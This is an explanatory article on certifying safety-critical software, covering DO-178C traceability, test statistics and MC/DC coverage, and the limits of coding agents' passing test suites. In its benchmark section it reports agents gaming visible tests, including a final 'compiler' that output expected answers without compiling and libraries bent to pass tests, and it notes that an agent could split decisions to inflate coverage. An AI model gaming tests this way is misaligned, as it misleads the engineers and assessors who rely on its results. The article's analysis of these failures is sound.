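# AI-written code and safety certification: why passing tests is not enough

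## What must be shown before safety-critical software is accepted?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people. It runs in flight controls, car brakes, railway signals and hospital drug pumps. Before such a product goes into service, it must be certified, which means that an authority or an assessor accepts, on documented evidence, that it meets the safety rules of its field. Tests supply some of the evidence. The rest comes from written requirements, records that link each requirement to the code that implements it, reviews by people who didn't write the code, and measurements of how much of the code the tests exercised.

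A growing share of ordinary software now comes from coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code with little human help. They are good at producing code that passes tests. Whether their code could also come with the other evidence that safety certification requires depends on what that evidence is. The rules that define it are older than the agents, and the main document for aircraft dates from 2011.

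### Who accepts what

Aviation regulators certify a whole aircraft, engine or piece of equipment, including its software. US rules for large aircraft require equipment to perform its intended function under foreseeable operating conditions, and they require failures with worse effects to be less likely. The rules contain almost nothing about software. The guidance for software is in a separate document, DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote it together, and EUROCAE publishes it as ED-12C.

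Legally, DO-178C is guidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulations, but not the only one. An applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. Europe has the same arrangement. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a manufacturer may use another route if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it for that product.

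The other route is difficult in practice. In June 2019 the two regulators and industry set up a task force to work out how to judge a different standard against DO-178C. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force “Abstraction Layer” Report #3* (2024) describes the resulting twenty criteria, which capture the aims of the existing aviation standards, and a plan to try them out on ISO 26262, the standard for cars. The regulators don't envisage applying the criteria when certifying individual products, because the results could then differ from project to project. So a company whose brake software satisfies ISO 26262 can't simply reuse that evidence to get the software approved for an aircraft. A company with its own theory of why AI-written code is safe would have at least as much persuading to do.

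In other industries, who makes the decision varies. In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, while European authorities approve each vehicle type before sale. Medical devices that need outside review go to the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and to private certifiers, called notified bodies, in the European Union. Independent assessors examine much of the evidence for railways and industrial plant.

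### One requirement, followed down to the machine

The evidence depends on a chain of documents, which is easiest to see in a real example. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes work on software that lets a drone detect and avoid other aircraft. The work aimed at Level B, the second strictest of DO-178C's five software levels. Each level sets a degree of rigour based on how bad a failure would be.

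The system requirements are at the top level and describe what the drone as a whole must do. One of them sets the range, azimuth (the angle to left and right) and elevation of the sky that the system must watch. The high-level requirements are below these and state what the software must do, but not how. The first covers detecting traffic inside that field of view. The low-level requirements come next and should be detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without asking for more information. One of them requires sensor inputs to be validated by checking that detection range, azimuth and elevation each fall within safe operating limits.

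The source code comes next, in this case written in C. A conventional code generator produced most of it from a design model, and the team wrote by hand the parts that join the subsystems. A compiler turns the source code into object code, the instructions that the processor executes. The tests come last. In requirements-based testing, every test comes from a written requirement and points back to it. For the requirement about sensor limits, a tester would feed in an azimuth just inside the limit, one exactly on it and one outside it, and would know from the requirement what should happen each time.

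The links between requirements, code and tests have to run in both directions, a property that engineers call traceability. An assessor can start from each requirement and check that some piece of code implements it and that some test exercises it. The assessor can also start from any line of code and ask why it is there. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, uses the term "extraneous code" for any code that doesn't trace to a system or software requirement, and the developer has to account for it. This is because DO-178C calls for confidence both that the software does what its requirements state and that it does nothing unintended.

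The Montréal team found many of the problems before they had any code. They wrote their high-level requirements in Alloy, a language with a tool that searches for cases where a logical claim fails. The tool found a scenario in which the software had identified a collision threat but no avoidance manoeuvre followed. The fault was in the wording of the requirements. One didn't specify when a manoeuvre should start, and another didn't specify which manoeuvre had priority when several threats appeared at once. A programmer could have implemented both faithfully, and the code could have passed tests based on them.

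The team rewrote the two requirements and added two derived requirements. A derived requirement is one that designers add during development and that doesn't follow directly from a higher one. The NASA engineer Holloway explains in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that derived requirements must go back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because they can't have considered a behaviour that didn't exist when they did their analysis.

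The object code also matters, because it is what runs on the aircraft. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, an article by two employees of the tool vendor LDRA, notes that compilers often produce object code whose structure doesn't map directly onto the source. At Level A the developer therefore has to verify any object code that has no counterpart in the source. The drone project didn't reach this step. It was a Level B exercise, and the team didn't fully carry out the integration phase, in which software and target hardware come together. It illustrates the paperwork well but isn't a complete case for certification.

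Under DO-178C, developers must show that their tests cover the high-level requirements at Levels A to D, and the low-level requirements only at Levels A to C (Chen, 2023, *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C*). Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the reasoning behind Level D and found that it rests on two claims. The high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements, and the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Source code plays little part in this reasoning. The FAA doesn't count it as part of the certified design at Level D, but from Level C upwards someone must account for the source code itself.

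### What an objective is

DO-178C sets objectives rather than prescribing a way of programming. Objectives are results that the developer has to demonstrate, such as "high-level requirements comply with system requirements". The standard also suggests activities that could achieve them and describes the evidence that would show success. The FAA expects an applicant to satisfy every objective for the software's level and to hand over any of the supporting data on request. Holloway and Graydon point out that applicants may replace the suggested activities with others if the authority agrees. This arrangement doesn't rule out code from a language model, but the developer must still demonstrate the same results as for any other code.

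Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer of an item must verify it. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* adds that the verifier need not work for a different company or report to a different manager, and that a tool can sometimes take the person's place.

The level determines how many objectives there are and how many of them need independence. *DO-178C Guidance* from Rapita Systems, another vendor of testing tools, gives one set of figures.

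| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence, per Rapita Systems | With independence, other published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that struggles to cope | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 8 | 5 |
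| D | Minor: a slightly smaller margin, some inconvenience | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two counts for independence differ by three at every level, apparently because only one includes a small group of objectives. Holloway also lists 63 objectives at Level C, while Rapita Systems lists 62. These differences matter little because, on any count, the work increases sharply from Level D to Level C, and the independence required increases sharply from C to B and again from B to A.

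Holloway sorted these objectives by the part each would play in an explicit argument that the software is acceptable. Of the 71 objectives at Level A, the strictest level, he judged that 21 directly concern whether the software is correct, 36 concern how much confidence to have in that conclusion, and 14 supply context. One of his examples is the objective that tests should execute every statement in the code. Software can be correct even if its tests skip half of it, but nobody would have good grounds for believing so. The sorting was preliminary, and he expected parts of it to change. By his count, though, about half of the Level A objectives concern the grounds for believing in the software, and a working program is not enough to provide those grounds.

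Holloway also inferred an assumption that DO-178C doesn't state, which is that other people, working under other standards, have found the hazards and put the right safety requirements into the system. DO-178C treats confidence in correctness as enough for safety only because of this assumption, since a program can correctly implement a bad requirement and still be unsafe. If those people missed something, code that meets the requirements will have the same gap.

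### Five standards side by side

Other industries have their own standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and several others are based on it, including ISO 26262, which adapts it to road vehicles. EN 50716 covers railway software and replaced EN 50128 in 2023. IEC 62304 sets out the life cycle of medical device software, from planning to maintenance. DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, was developed separately from IEC 61508.

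All but one of the five use structural coverage, a measure of which parts of the code the tests exercised. Statement coverage means that every statement ran at least once. Decision coverage, which most other fields call branch coverage, means that every decision came out both true and false. The most demanding measure in the table is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

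| Standard | Levels, mildest first | Structural coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | E, D, C, B, A | **Requires** statement coverage at C, B and A, decision coverage at B and A, MC/DC at A. Nothing at D. | **Requires** a separate verifier for listed objectives, from a handful at D to 30 or more at A. |
| ISO 26262, 2018 edition (cars) | ASIL A, B, C, D | **Requires** developers to measure coverage but **recommends** the measure: most strongly statement coverage at A and B, branch coverage at B to D, MC/DC at D. | **Requires** a safety assessor from outside the team at C and from outside the department at D. |
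| IEC 61508, 2010 edition (industry) | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | **Recommends**, most strongly, full statement coverage from SIL 2, branch coverage from SIL 3, MC/DC at SIL 4. | **Requires** a safety assessor who is at least an independent person at SIL 1, rising to an independent organisation at SIL 4. |
| IEC 62304, 2006 with 2015 amendment (medical devices) | Class A, B, C | Sets no coverage measure. | Sets no graded requirement. |
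| EN 50716 (railways) | Basic integrity, SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | **Recommends**, most strongly, statement coverage from SIL 1 and branch coverage from SIL 3. | **Requires** a verifier other than the designer or programmer from SIL 1, and an independent assessor. |

ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level and SIL for safety integrity level. The letters can confuse people who move between fields, because A is the strictest level for aircraft but the mildest for cars and medical devices.

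A recommendation in these standards is stronger than it sounds. Under IEC 61508, a team that skips a "highly recommended" technique has to write down why and get the assessor to agree. The team can still negotiate, which DO-178C mostly doesn't allow. The independence column also mixes two kinds of independence. The DO-178C entry is about who checks each document, test and piece of code, while the entries for cars and industry are about the assessor who judges the project's safety work as a whole. A car project could therefore meet its entry even if programmers checked much of their own work.

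### Coding rules and coding agents

A coding standard is a list of rules that restricts how programmers may use a language. MISRA C, the best known in this field, bars or limits features of C that are legal but easy to get wrong. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, DO-178C requires developers to adopt a coding standard but lets them choose which one. A tool can check many of the rules automatically. When Zrelli and colleagues first scanned their mix of generated and handwritten C, the tool reported multiple breaches of rules that MISRA C classes as required. They corrected the code and rescanned it until none remained.

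AI-written code is a separate subject from AI inside a product. A neural network that recognises pedestrians runs in the car, and its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that nobody can trace individually to a requirement. A coding agent is used during development and does not run in the aircraft or the pump. It writes source code in C or Ada, which a reviewer can read and trace like code written by a person. The chain from requirement to object code applies to it unchanged.

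The agent works in a loop. It starts with a task in plain language and a copy of the project's files. The language model outputs an action, such as opening a file, changing some lines, running the compiler or running the tests. An ordinary program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, including the error message if a test fails. The model then outputs the next action based on that result. This can go on for hundreds of steps.

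A coding agent's run ends when the model outputs a closing message instead of another action, or when the time or money runs out. There is no other stopping criterion unless an engineer adds one. The agent usually gets pass-or-fail results only from the compiler and the tests, so a typical run stops once the code compiles and the available tests pass. The agent may have written some of those tests itself a few minutes earlier.

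Engineers can set a stricter standard by adding more automated checks. For example, they can keep the loop running until a MISRA checker finds no violations or a coverage tool reports that every statement has run. Several of DO-178C's objectives can be checked this way, but others can't. No command checks whether a requirement is accurate, or whether the safety assessors have considered a derived requirement.

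## What does a passing test suite prove?

A coding agent's run typically ends with a passing test suite. This proves only that the program gave the expected outputs on the inputs in the suite. Any broader claim is an inference, and its strength depends on how the tests were chosen and whether the programmer was writing code to pass them.

### A very small sample

A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible input pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A suite of a million tests, which is a lot for one function, covers about one pair in 18 trillion. Most real programs also store values that affect later outputs. If the output depends on one stored 32-bit value, the number of combinations grows by a factor of 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

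Engineers in other fields can rely on small samples because physical things mostly behave smoothly. A bridge that holds forty tonnes will hold thirty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software lacks this continuity and that its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Suppose the function calculates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed. It could be right for every closing speed except zero. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including a closing speed of zero.

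A competent tester would include the zero deliberately. Testers choose values at and around the limits because faults are more common there, so a small suite chosen this way is far better than a random one of the same size. But this only works for limits that somebody thought of. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. Another example in the paper mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on the next leap day.

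The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, allows exhaustive testing as a way to find design errors in simple systems. According to the circular, such testing may be impossible for complex systems because nobody can determine all their possible states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run.

### Three billion hours

Two papers from 1993 showed that, for software in the most critical roles, it would take far too long to measure the failure rate by testing. Without trying every input, a team could estimate how often software will fail in service by running it for a long time under realistic conditions and counting the failures. Insurers and hardware engineers routinely use similar methods.

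The FAA's guideline for a catastrophic failure is an average probability on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour, or about one failure in a billion hours. If software could cause such a failure by itself, its failure rate would have to be at least that low. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and the risk is higher when an aircraft has many critical systems.

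Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program's failures as random because its inputs are unpredictable, even though the program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Let p be the probability that the program fails on any one input, and K the number of inputs it handles per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

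If a program has run for t hours without failures, the highest failure rate that is still believable is usually taken to be the 95% upper bound. This is the rate at which a failure-free run of that length would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t, so a thousand failure-free hours support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per thousand hours. To support a claim of 10^-9 per hour, the team needs 3 × 10^9 failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. An advisory table in IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists the same 3 × 10^9 hours at 95% confidence for the strictest level of continuously operating software, and 4.6 × 10^9 hours at 99%.

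Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and updates as evidence comes in. After t hours without failure, this observer should give only even odds that the program will run another t hours without failing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours can't conclude that the program will typically run for a million hours before failing, unless they more or less believed it before testing.

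Fixing faults as they turn up, which is how coding agents work, doesn't get around the problem. Each fix produces a new program, and a bad fix can make it worse than the old one. The remaining faults also get harder to find, because the ones that show up often are found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program and its failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. On that trend, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

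The calculation rests on assumptions, most of which are generous to the software. The test inputs must be representative, occurring as often as they would in service. The probability of failure must stay constant, the program must not change, and every wrong output must be detected. Daniels and Tudor object strongly to the assumption of constant probability. The counter and leap year examples both violate it, and without it, running a million copies for an hour each can't be assumed equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor conclude that statistical testing leads to overconfidence. If they are right, 340,000 years is optimistic.

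Enough testing is feasible for some systems. Butler and Finelli worked out that the required time depends on how often the software gets an input in service. A flight control system gets ten or more inputs a second. If a system needed to act only once a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would drop from over a million years to 1.3 years. Computers have also become much faster, so a team can now simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their own earlier paper, but say that the doubt is then about whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the test oracle, which decides if an output is correct, can be trusted over billions of cases.

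### What the standards ask for instead

This is why aviation authorities don't ask for a measured software failure rate. Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it, and that the available methods of predicting one did not give results that deserve confidence. For complex systems, the FAA instead uses development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The requirements, links, reviews and coverage measurements of DO-178C are the software part of that work. IEC 61508 allows more use of statistics and recommends probabilistic testing alongside its other techniques.

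Littlewood and Strigini thought this other evidence was no better. They summarised the aviation position, somewhat harshly, as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can demonstrate it, and then accepting another method that is also insufficient. A good process doesn't guarantee a good product. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the estimated chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure.

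Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly thirty years, investigators had not attributed a single hull loss in passenger service to DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. In the accidents that software did contribute to, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the requirements were unsafe and the software met them, so a test suite based on those requirements would have passed.

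The record is impressive, though it can't show which parts of the process produced it. It also predates coding agents. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a track record applies only to similar products built with similar methods, and that nobody knows how to measure the similarity. Most of the record might still apply to a team that replaces its programmers with an agent and changes nothing else, but little of it would apply if the team also dropped its reviews and relied on the tests.

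### When the tests steer the writer

So far we have assumed that one person writes the program and another then tests a sample of its behaviour, so the tests don't influence how the program is written. When a coding agent revises its program until the visible tests pass, nearly every finished program passes them, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose that half of all candidate programs are correct, that correct programs always pass, and that a wrong one passes by luck 5% of the time. A program that passes has about a 95% chance of being correct. If an agent then revises the wrong programs against the same tests until 80% of them pass while still being wrong, that chance falls to about 56%. These numbers are invented, and real revisions also make some wrong programs correct, which raises the chance. The net effect depends on how many revisions fix the fault and how many only fix the test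 result.

Researchers measure this balance by keeping some tests hidden. In 2023 a project called EvalPlus added many more tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming exercises, each a single function of a few lines, and the scores of that year's language models fell. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks closer to the work agents do now, ranging from a parser for a simple data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. In each task the agent got a written specification and a set of visible tests that it could run any number of times, while a second set of tests stayed hidden.

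The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables, and another that it can group rows. A hidden test would join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in one query. Zhao and colleagues say the hidden tests add no requirements, because the specification already covers the combinations. They also report having a reference program for each task that passes both sets of tests. They made about 2,000 runs with three agent tools: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models.

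Nearly every model came close to a full score on the visible tests, but the hidden scores were lower and varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three strategies for organising its search for a better version. The gap also grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, size is a crude predictor, because the fit explained only about a fifth of the variation.

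Four of the programs show how different the reasons for a gap can be.

| Program in the SpecBench experiments | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| SQL database with separately built features | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler, genuine attempt from early in a run | 53% | 43% |
| C compiler, final choice of the same run | 97% | 0% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

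The database had separate code for each feature and no shared record of which columns came from which table. Each feature worked alone, but a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the results failed because the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had brought in. This structure comes from fixing one failing test after another with no reason to design the program as a whole, which nobody would call cheating.

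The two compilers from the same run show cheating, or at least its result. The search found a real compiler but dropped it because it scored lower on the visible tests than the final program, which produced the expected answers without compiling anything. Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, and faults like the database's were much more common.

The last compiler is probably the most instructive for safety work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, and nobody tuned it to SpecBench. Its developers tested it on a respected collection of over 900 C programs, and it passed them all. It also handled more than 97% of SpecBench's valid programs that combine features. But it didn't reject invalid programs, such as one that passed three arguments to a function that takes two. The 900 programs were all valid, so none tested whether the compiler would reject invalid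 code. The drone software of Zrelli and colleagues had a similar requirement, to check that sensor readings fall within safe limits, and a test suite of ordinary readings would have missed the absence of that check.

Zhao and colleagues overstate their case when they call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking". Hidden tests that combine features are harder, so a programmer who had never seen the visible tests would also do worse on them. Their own follow-up also suggests that reward hacking doesn't explain the whole gap. When they showed the agents tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks. The gap measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality, but not whether the agent took a shortcut or found the job too hard.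 That difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust the program.

Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of task. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build AI agents to a written requirement. Eleven of the runs that started from scratch scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library, in 18 runs under three conditions. In some runs they could run 222 tests of the table's behaviour but couldn't read them, so they couldn't copy the answers. Without those tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With them, the agents satisfied the tests at the expense of the library they had been asked for. The tests did check how the table behaved, but not whether anyone could reuse the code. Tests of behaviour also miss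 much of what certification requires. For example, a function can behave correctly and still trace to no requirement.

### Hidden tests miss faults too

Keeping the tests secret removes the steering, but the sampling problem remains. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which uses hidden tests to check the corrections that agents submit. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for it, aimed at code the old tests hadn't exercised and at plausible-looking mistakes. They then retested 11,041 passing corrections from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, almost one in five, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

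Tests can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of one solution. The original tests have this fault too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flagged 117 of the 500 tasks for tests that require more than the task describes. It flagged 13% of the quick fixes and 58% of the tasks that would take a person over an hour. So a correct program sometimes fails, and the published scores contain errors in both directions. In a certified project, a reviewer should catch such a test because it doesn't trace to any requirement.

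*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used a different check on the same 500 problems. It specified mathematically what each correction should do for all inputs, not just a sample, and compared the corrections of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, with these specifications. About a quarter of the corrections that had passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. AI agents wrote most of the specifications, so although other checks screened them, a few of the verdicts may be mistaken. Still, two quite different methods put the share of passing corrections that are wrong between a fifth and a quarter, and it would be odd if both were far off in the same direction.

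### The case for heavy testing

Strong agents can still write good programs, and they do well on tests they have never seen when the specification is precise. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six agents detailed descriptions of 165 open-source applications, typically over 5,000 words each, and had them write the programs. GPT-6 Astra's programs passed 92.7% of the hidden reference tests and Claude Opus 5's passed 91.8%. Improvements that agents make on one set of problems can also carry over to new ones. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), four agents improved a human-designed scheduling algorithm on one set of problems. On 180 larger problems, their versions left average gaps in solution quality of 0.45% to 1.08%, against 2.05% for the original. The SpecBench results are consistent with this, since stronger models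 had smaller gaps on that benchmark and the models tested are no longer the newest.

These results are strong evidence against the view that agents merely memorise tests, but they depend on unusually good specifications. Egashira and colleagues derived each description from the reference tests themselves and kept correcting it until it caused few of the remaining failures. Few engineering projects start with requirements like that. A score of 92.7% on a suite of typical size, 679 tests, also means about 50 failed tests.

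Automated testing also finds many faults, including when agents write the tests. Egashira and colleagues made copies of each application, with one deliberate fault per copy, and counted how many the agents' test suites detected. The best suites, from Claude Opus 5, detected 55.5% for about ten dollars per application. They missed almost half the faults even though 96% of their tests were valid. The suites tended to be too small and to leave out the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the fault.

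Some programmers think that enough testing and measurement makes reading the code unnecessary. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on readable code. Martin announced in July 2026 that he no longer read the code his agents wrote, but surrounded them with tests and quality measurements and had very high confidence in the result. He has since partly retreated from this way of working, but Seemann takes the idea seriously. Seemann argues that human reviewers miss faults too, so it is unfair to demand that a process without them be perfect when it only has to be better than the one it replaces.

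This is a fair standard for most software, and a company can check whether its software meets it by counting the faults that reach customers. With flight controls, there are almost no such faults to count. Butler and Finelli observed that experiments can compare ways of developing software only where failures are fairly frequent, and that the method that does better there may not do better at one failure in a billion hours. A team could show that its agents and their tests leave half as many faults as its programmers used to, which would be a good reason to use the agents, but it would still not have measured how often the remaining faults will cause failures in flight.

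## What does structural coverage reveal that passing tests do not?

A passing test suite provides no evidence about code that never ran during the tests. Structural coverage tools identify that code by recording which parts of the program the tests exercise and listing the rest. Most tools insert small pieces of code, called probes, into a copy of the program to record each time a statement runs or a condition takes a value. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the predecessor of DO-178C, warns that probes can change a program's timing, its memory use and even the instructions that the compiler produces. The usual safeguard is to run the same tests on the original program and compare the results.

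### One decision, three measures

Suppose a drone must warn its operator when its radar (A) or its transponder receiver (B) has detected another aircraft and the drone is in the air (C). A programmer might write this as `if ((A || B) && C) warn();`. A, B and C are conditions, the smallest parts of the code that can be true or false. The whole expression, (A or B) and C, is a decision. TFT means a test in which A is true, B is false and C is true.

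The test TFT alone gives full statement coverage, because it makes the decision true and every statement runs, including `warn()`. Decision coverage also needs a test that makes the decision false, such as FFT. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had left out B or C. Without B the drone would ignore its transponder receiver, and without C it would give warnings while parked.

Also requiring each condition to be true in some test and false in another doesn't help much. Two tests, one with all three conditions true (TTT) and one with all three false (FFF), satisfy that rule, and both would pass even if the code checked only the radar.

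For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which that condition alone changes the result. Four tests are enough here.

| Test | Situation | Required result | Code without B | Code without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | Radar detection, in the air | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| FFT | No detection, in the air | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| FTT | Transponder detection, in the air | Warning | **No warning** | Warning |
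| TFF | Radar detection, on the ground | No warning | No warning | **Warning** |

TFT and FFT differ only in A and give different results, so A has an effect. In the same way, FTT and FFT show that B has an effect, and TFT and TFF show that C does. Test FTT fails if the code omits B, and test TFF fails if it omits C.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, because pairs can share tests, as A and B share FFT here. Testing every combination would take 2^n tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second. At that rate, testing all the combinations would take almost 22 years, while the 37 tests for MC/DC would take under half a second.

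Decisions that large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of 20,256 logical expressions in five Level A systems from two aircraft models in 1995, two had 36 or more conditions and about 81% had only one. MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage when there is only one condition. Shape of Code's *MC/DC a step towards safety critical Open source software*, a 2024 blog post, reports that around 90% of if-statements in C programs have a single condition. Ordinary test suites still fall far short of full MC/DC. The same post reports MC/DC coverage of around 2.33% for the Linux kernel.

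### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The pairs above follow the unique-cause rule, under which only one condition changes between the two tests. A looser rule, called masking, lets other conditions change too if they can't have affected the result. If the suite contained TTF instead of TFF, no two tests would differ only in C, so the suite would fail the unique-cause rule. Under masking, TFT and TTF would still show the effect of C. B also changes between them, but A is true in both, so "A or B" is true either way.

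Lee and Nam (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, formally define a masking pair for a condition as two tests with different values of that condition and different results, where flipping the condition alone in either test would flip its result. In the example, flipping C alone flips the result whenever A or B is true, but flipping A alone does so only when B is false and C is true.

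Masking is useful when a condition appears twice, as in (A and B) or (A and C). The aviation standard counts the two As as separate conditions, but changing one always changes the other. According to Lee and Nam, only 70 of the 20,256 avionics expressions repeated a condition like this. The older DO-178B described only the unique-cause rule, though authorities came to accept masking in practice. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes between the two versions, explains that DO-178C's new definition officially permits masking.

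Both rules apply to one decision at a time, which leaves a loophole. Hayhurst and colleagues split a decision of the same form into two steps. In the drone example, the first step would store "A or B" in a variable X, and the second would test "X and C". The tests TFT, FTF and FFT would then give full MC/DC for each step. But in the only test with a transponder detection, the drone is on the ground, so no test shows that the transponder receiver can cause a warning. Lee and Nam, citing earlier research, point out that developers can deliberately restructure code to make coverage easier to reach. A coding agent told only to raise the coverage figure could split the decision in the same way.

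### Faults that survive full MC/DC

Even without such tricks, the four tests for the drone don't prove that the decision is right. Suppose the code checks for "A or B, but not both" where it should check for "A or B". All four tests still pass and still give full MC/DC. But the drone stays silent when the radar and the transponder receiver both detect an aircraft, which is when the evidence of a threat is strongest. Three true-or-false inputs have eight combinations, and the tests try only four of them.

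MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the code. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement to set an output when altitude is greater than 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC because the comparison is false once and true once. They would give the same results if the programmer had typed 25,000 by mistake. Good tests based on the requirement would use 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501.

The worst case is a condition missing from the code. Suppose a coding agent omits the transponder receiver and writes "A and C". A coverage tool measures only this two-condition decision, so TFT, FFT and TFF are enough for 100% MC/DC, and all three tests pass. Only FTT would fail. A tester would have to derive that test from the requirement, which mentions a transponder receiver, because neither the code nor the coverage report shows that the test is missing.

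Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) report in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, that checking that every requirement has tests will generally find functions the programmer failed to implement, while structural coverage will generally find functions nobody specified. Neither method is good at finding the other kind of problem, so DO-178C requires both.

### Coverage is a measurement of tests that already exist

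Under DO-178C, coverage is a check on tests that engineers have already derived from the requirements. People often treat it instead as a kind of testing, with 100% as a target to reach by any means. The engineers write the tests first, including tests of abnormal inputs, and a reviewer confirms that every requirement has enough tests. Then the engineers run the tests with the coverage tool switched on. If some code hasn't run, they find out why.

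Tests written from the code don't count towards structural coverage. DO-178A, from 1985, called for structural testing, meaning tests designed from the code, without saying what kind. DO-178B dropped this in 1992, but some teams kept writing such tests, so DO-178C states explicitly that only requirements-based tests earn credit for structural coverage. Official clarifications that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce add that code that has run counts as exercised only if somebody compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to.

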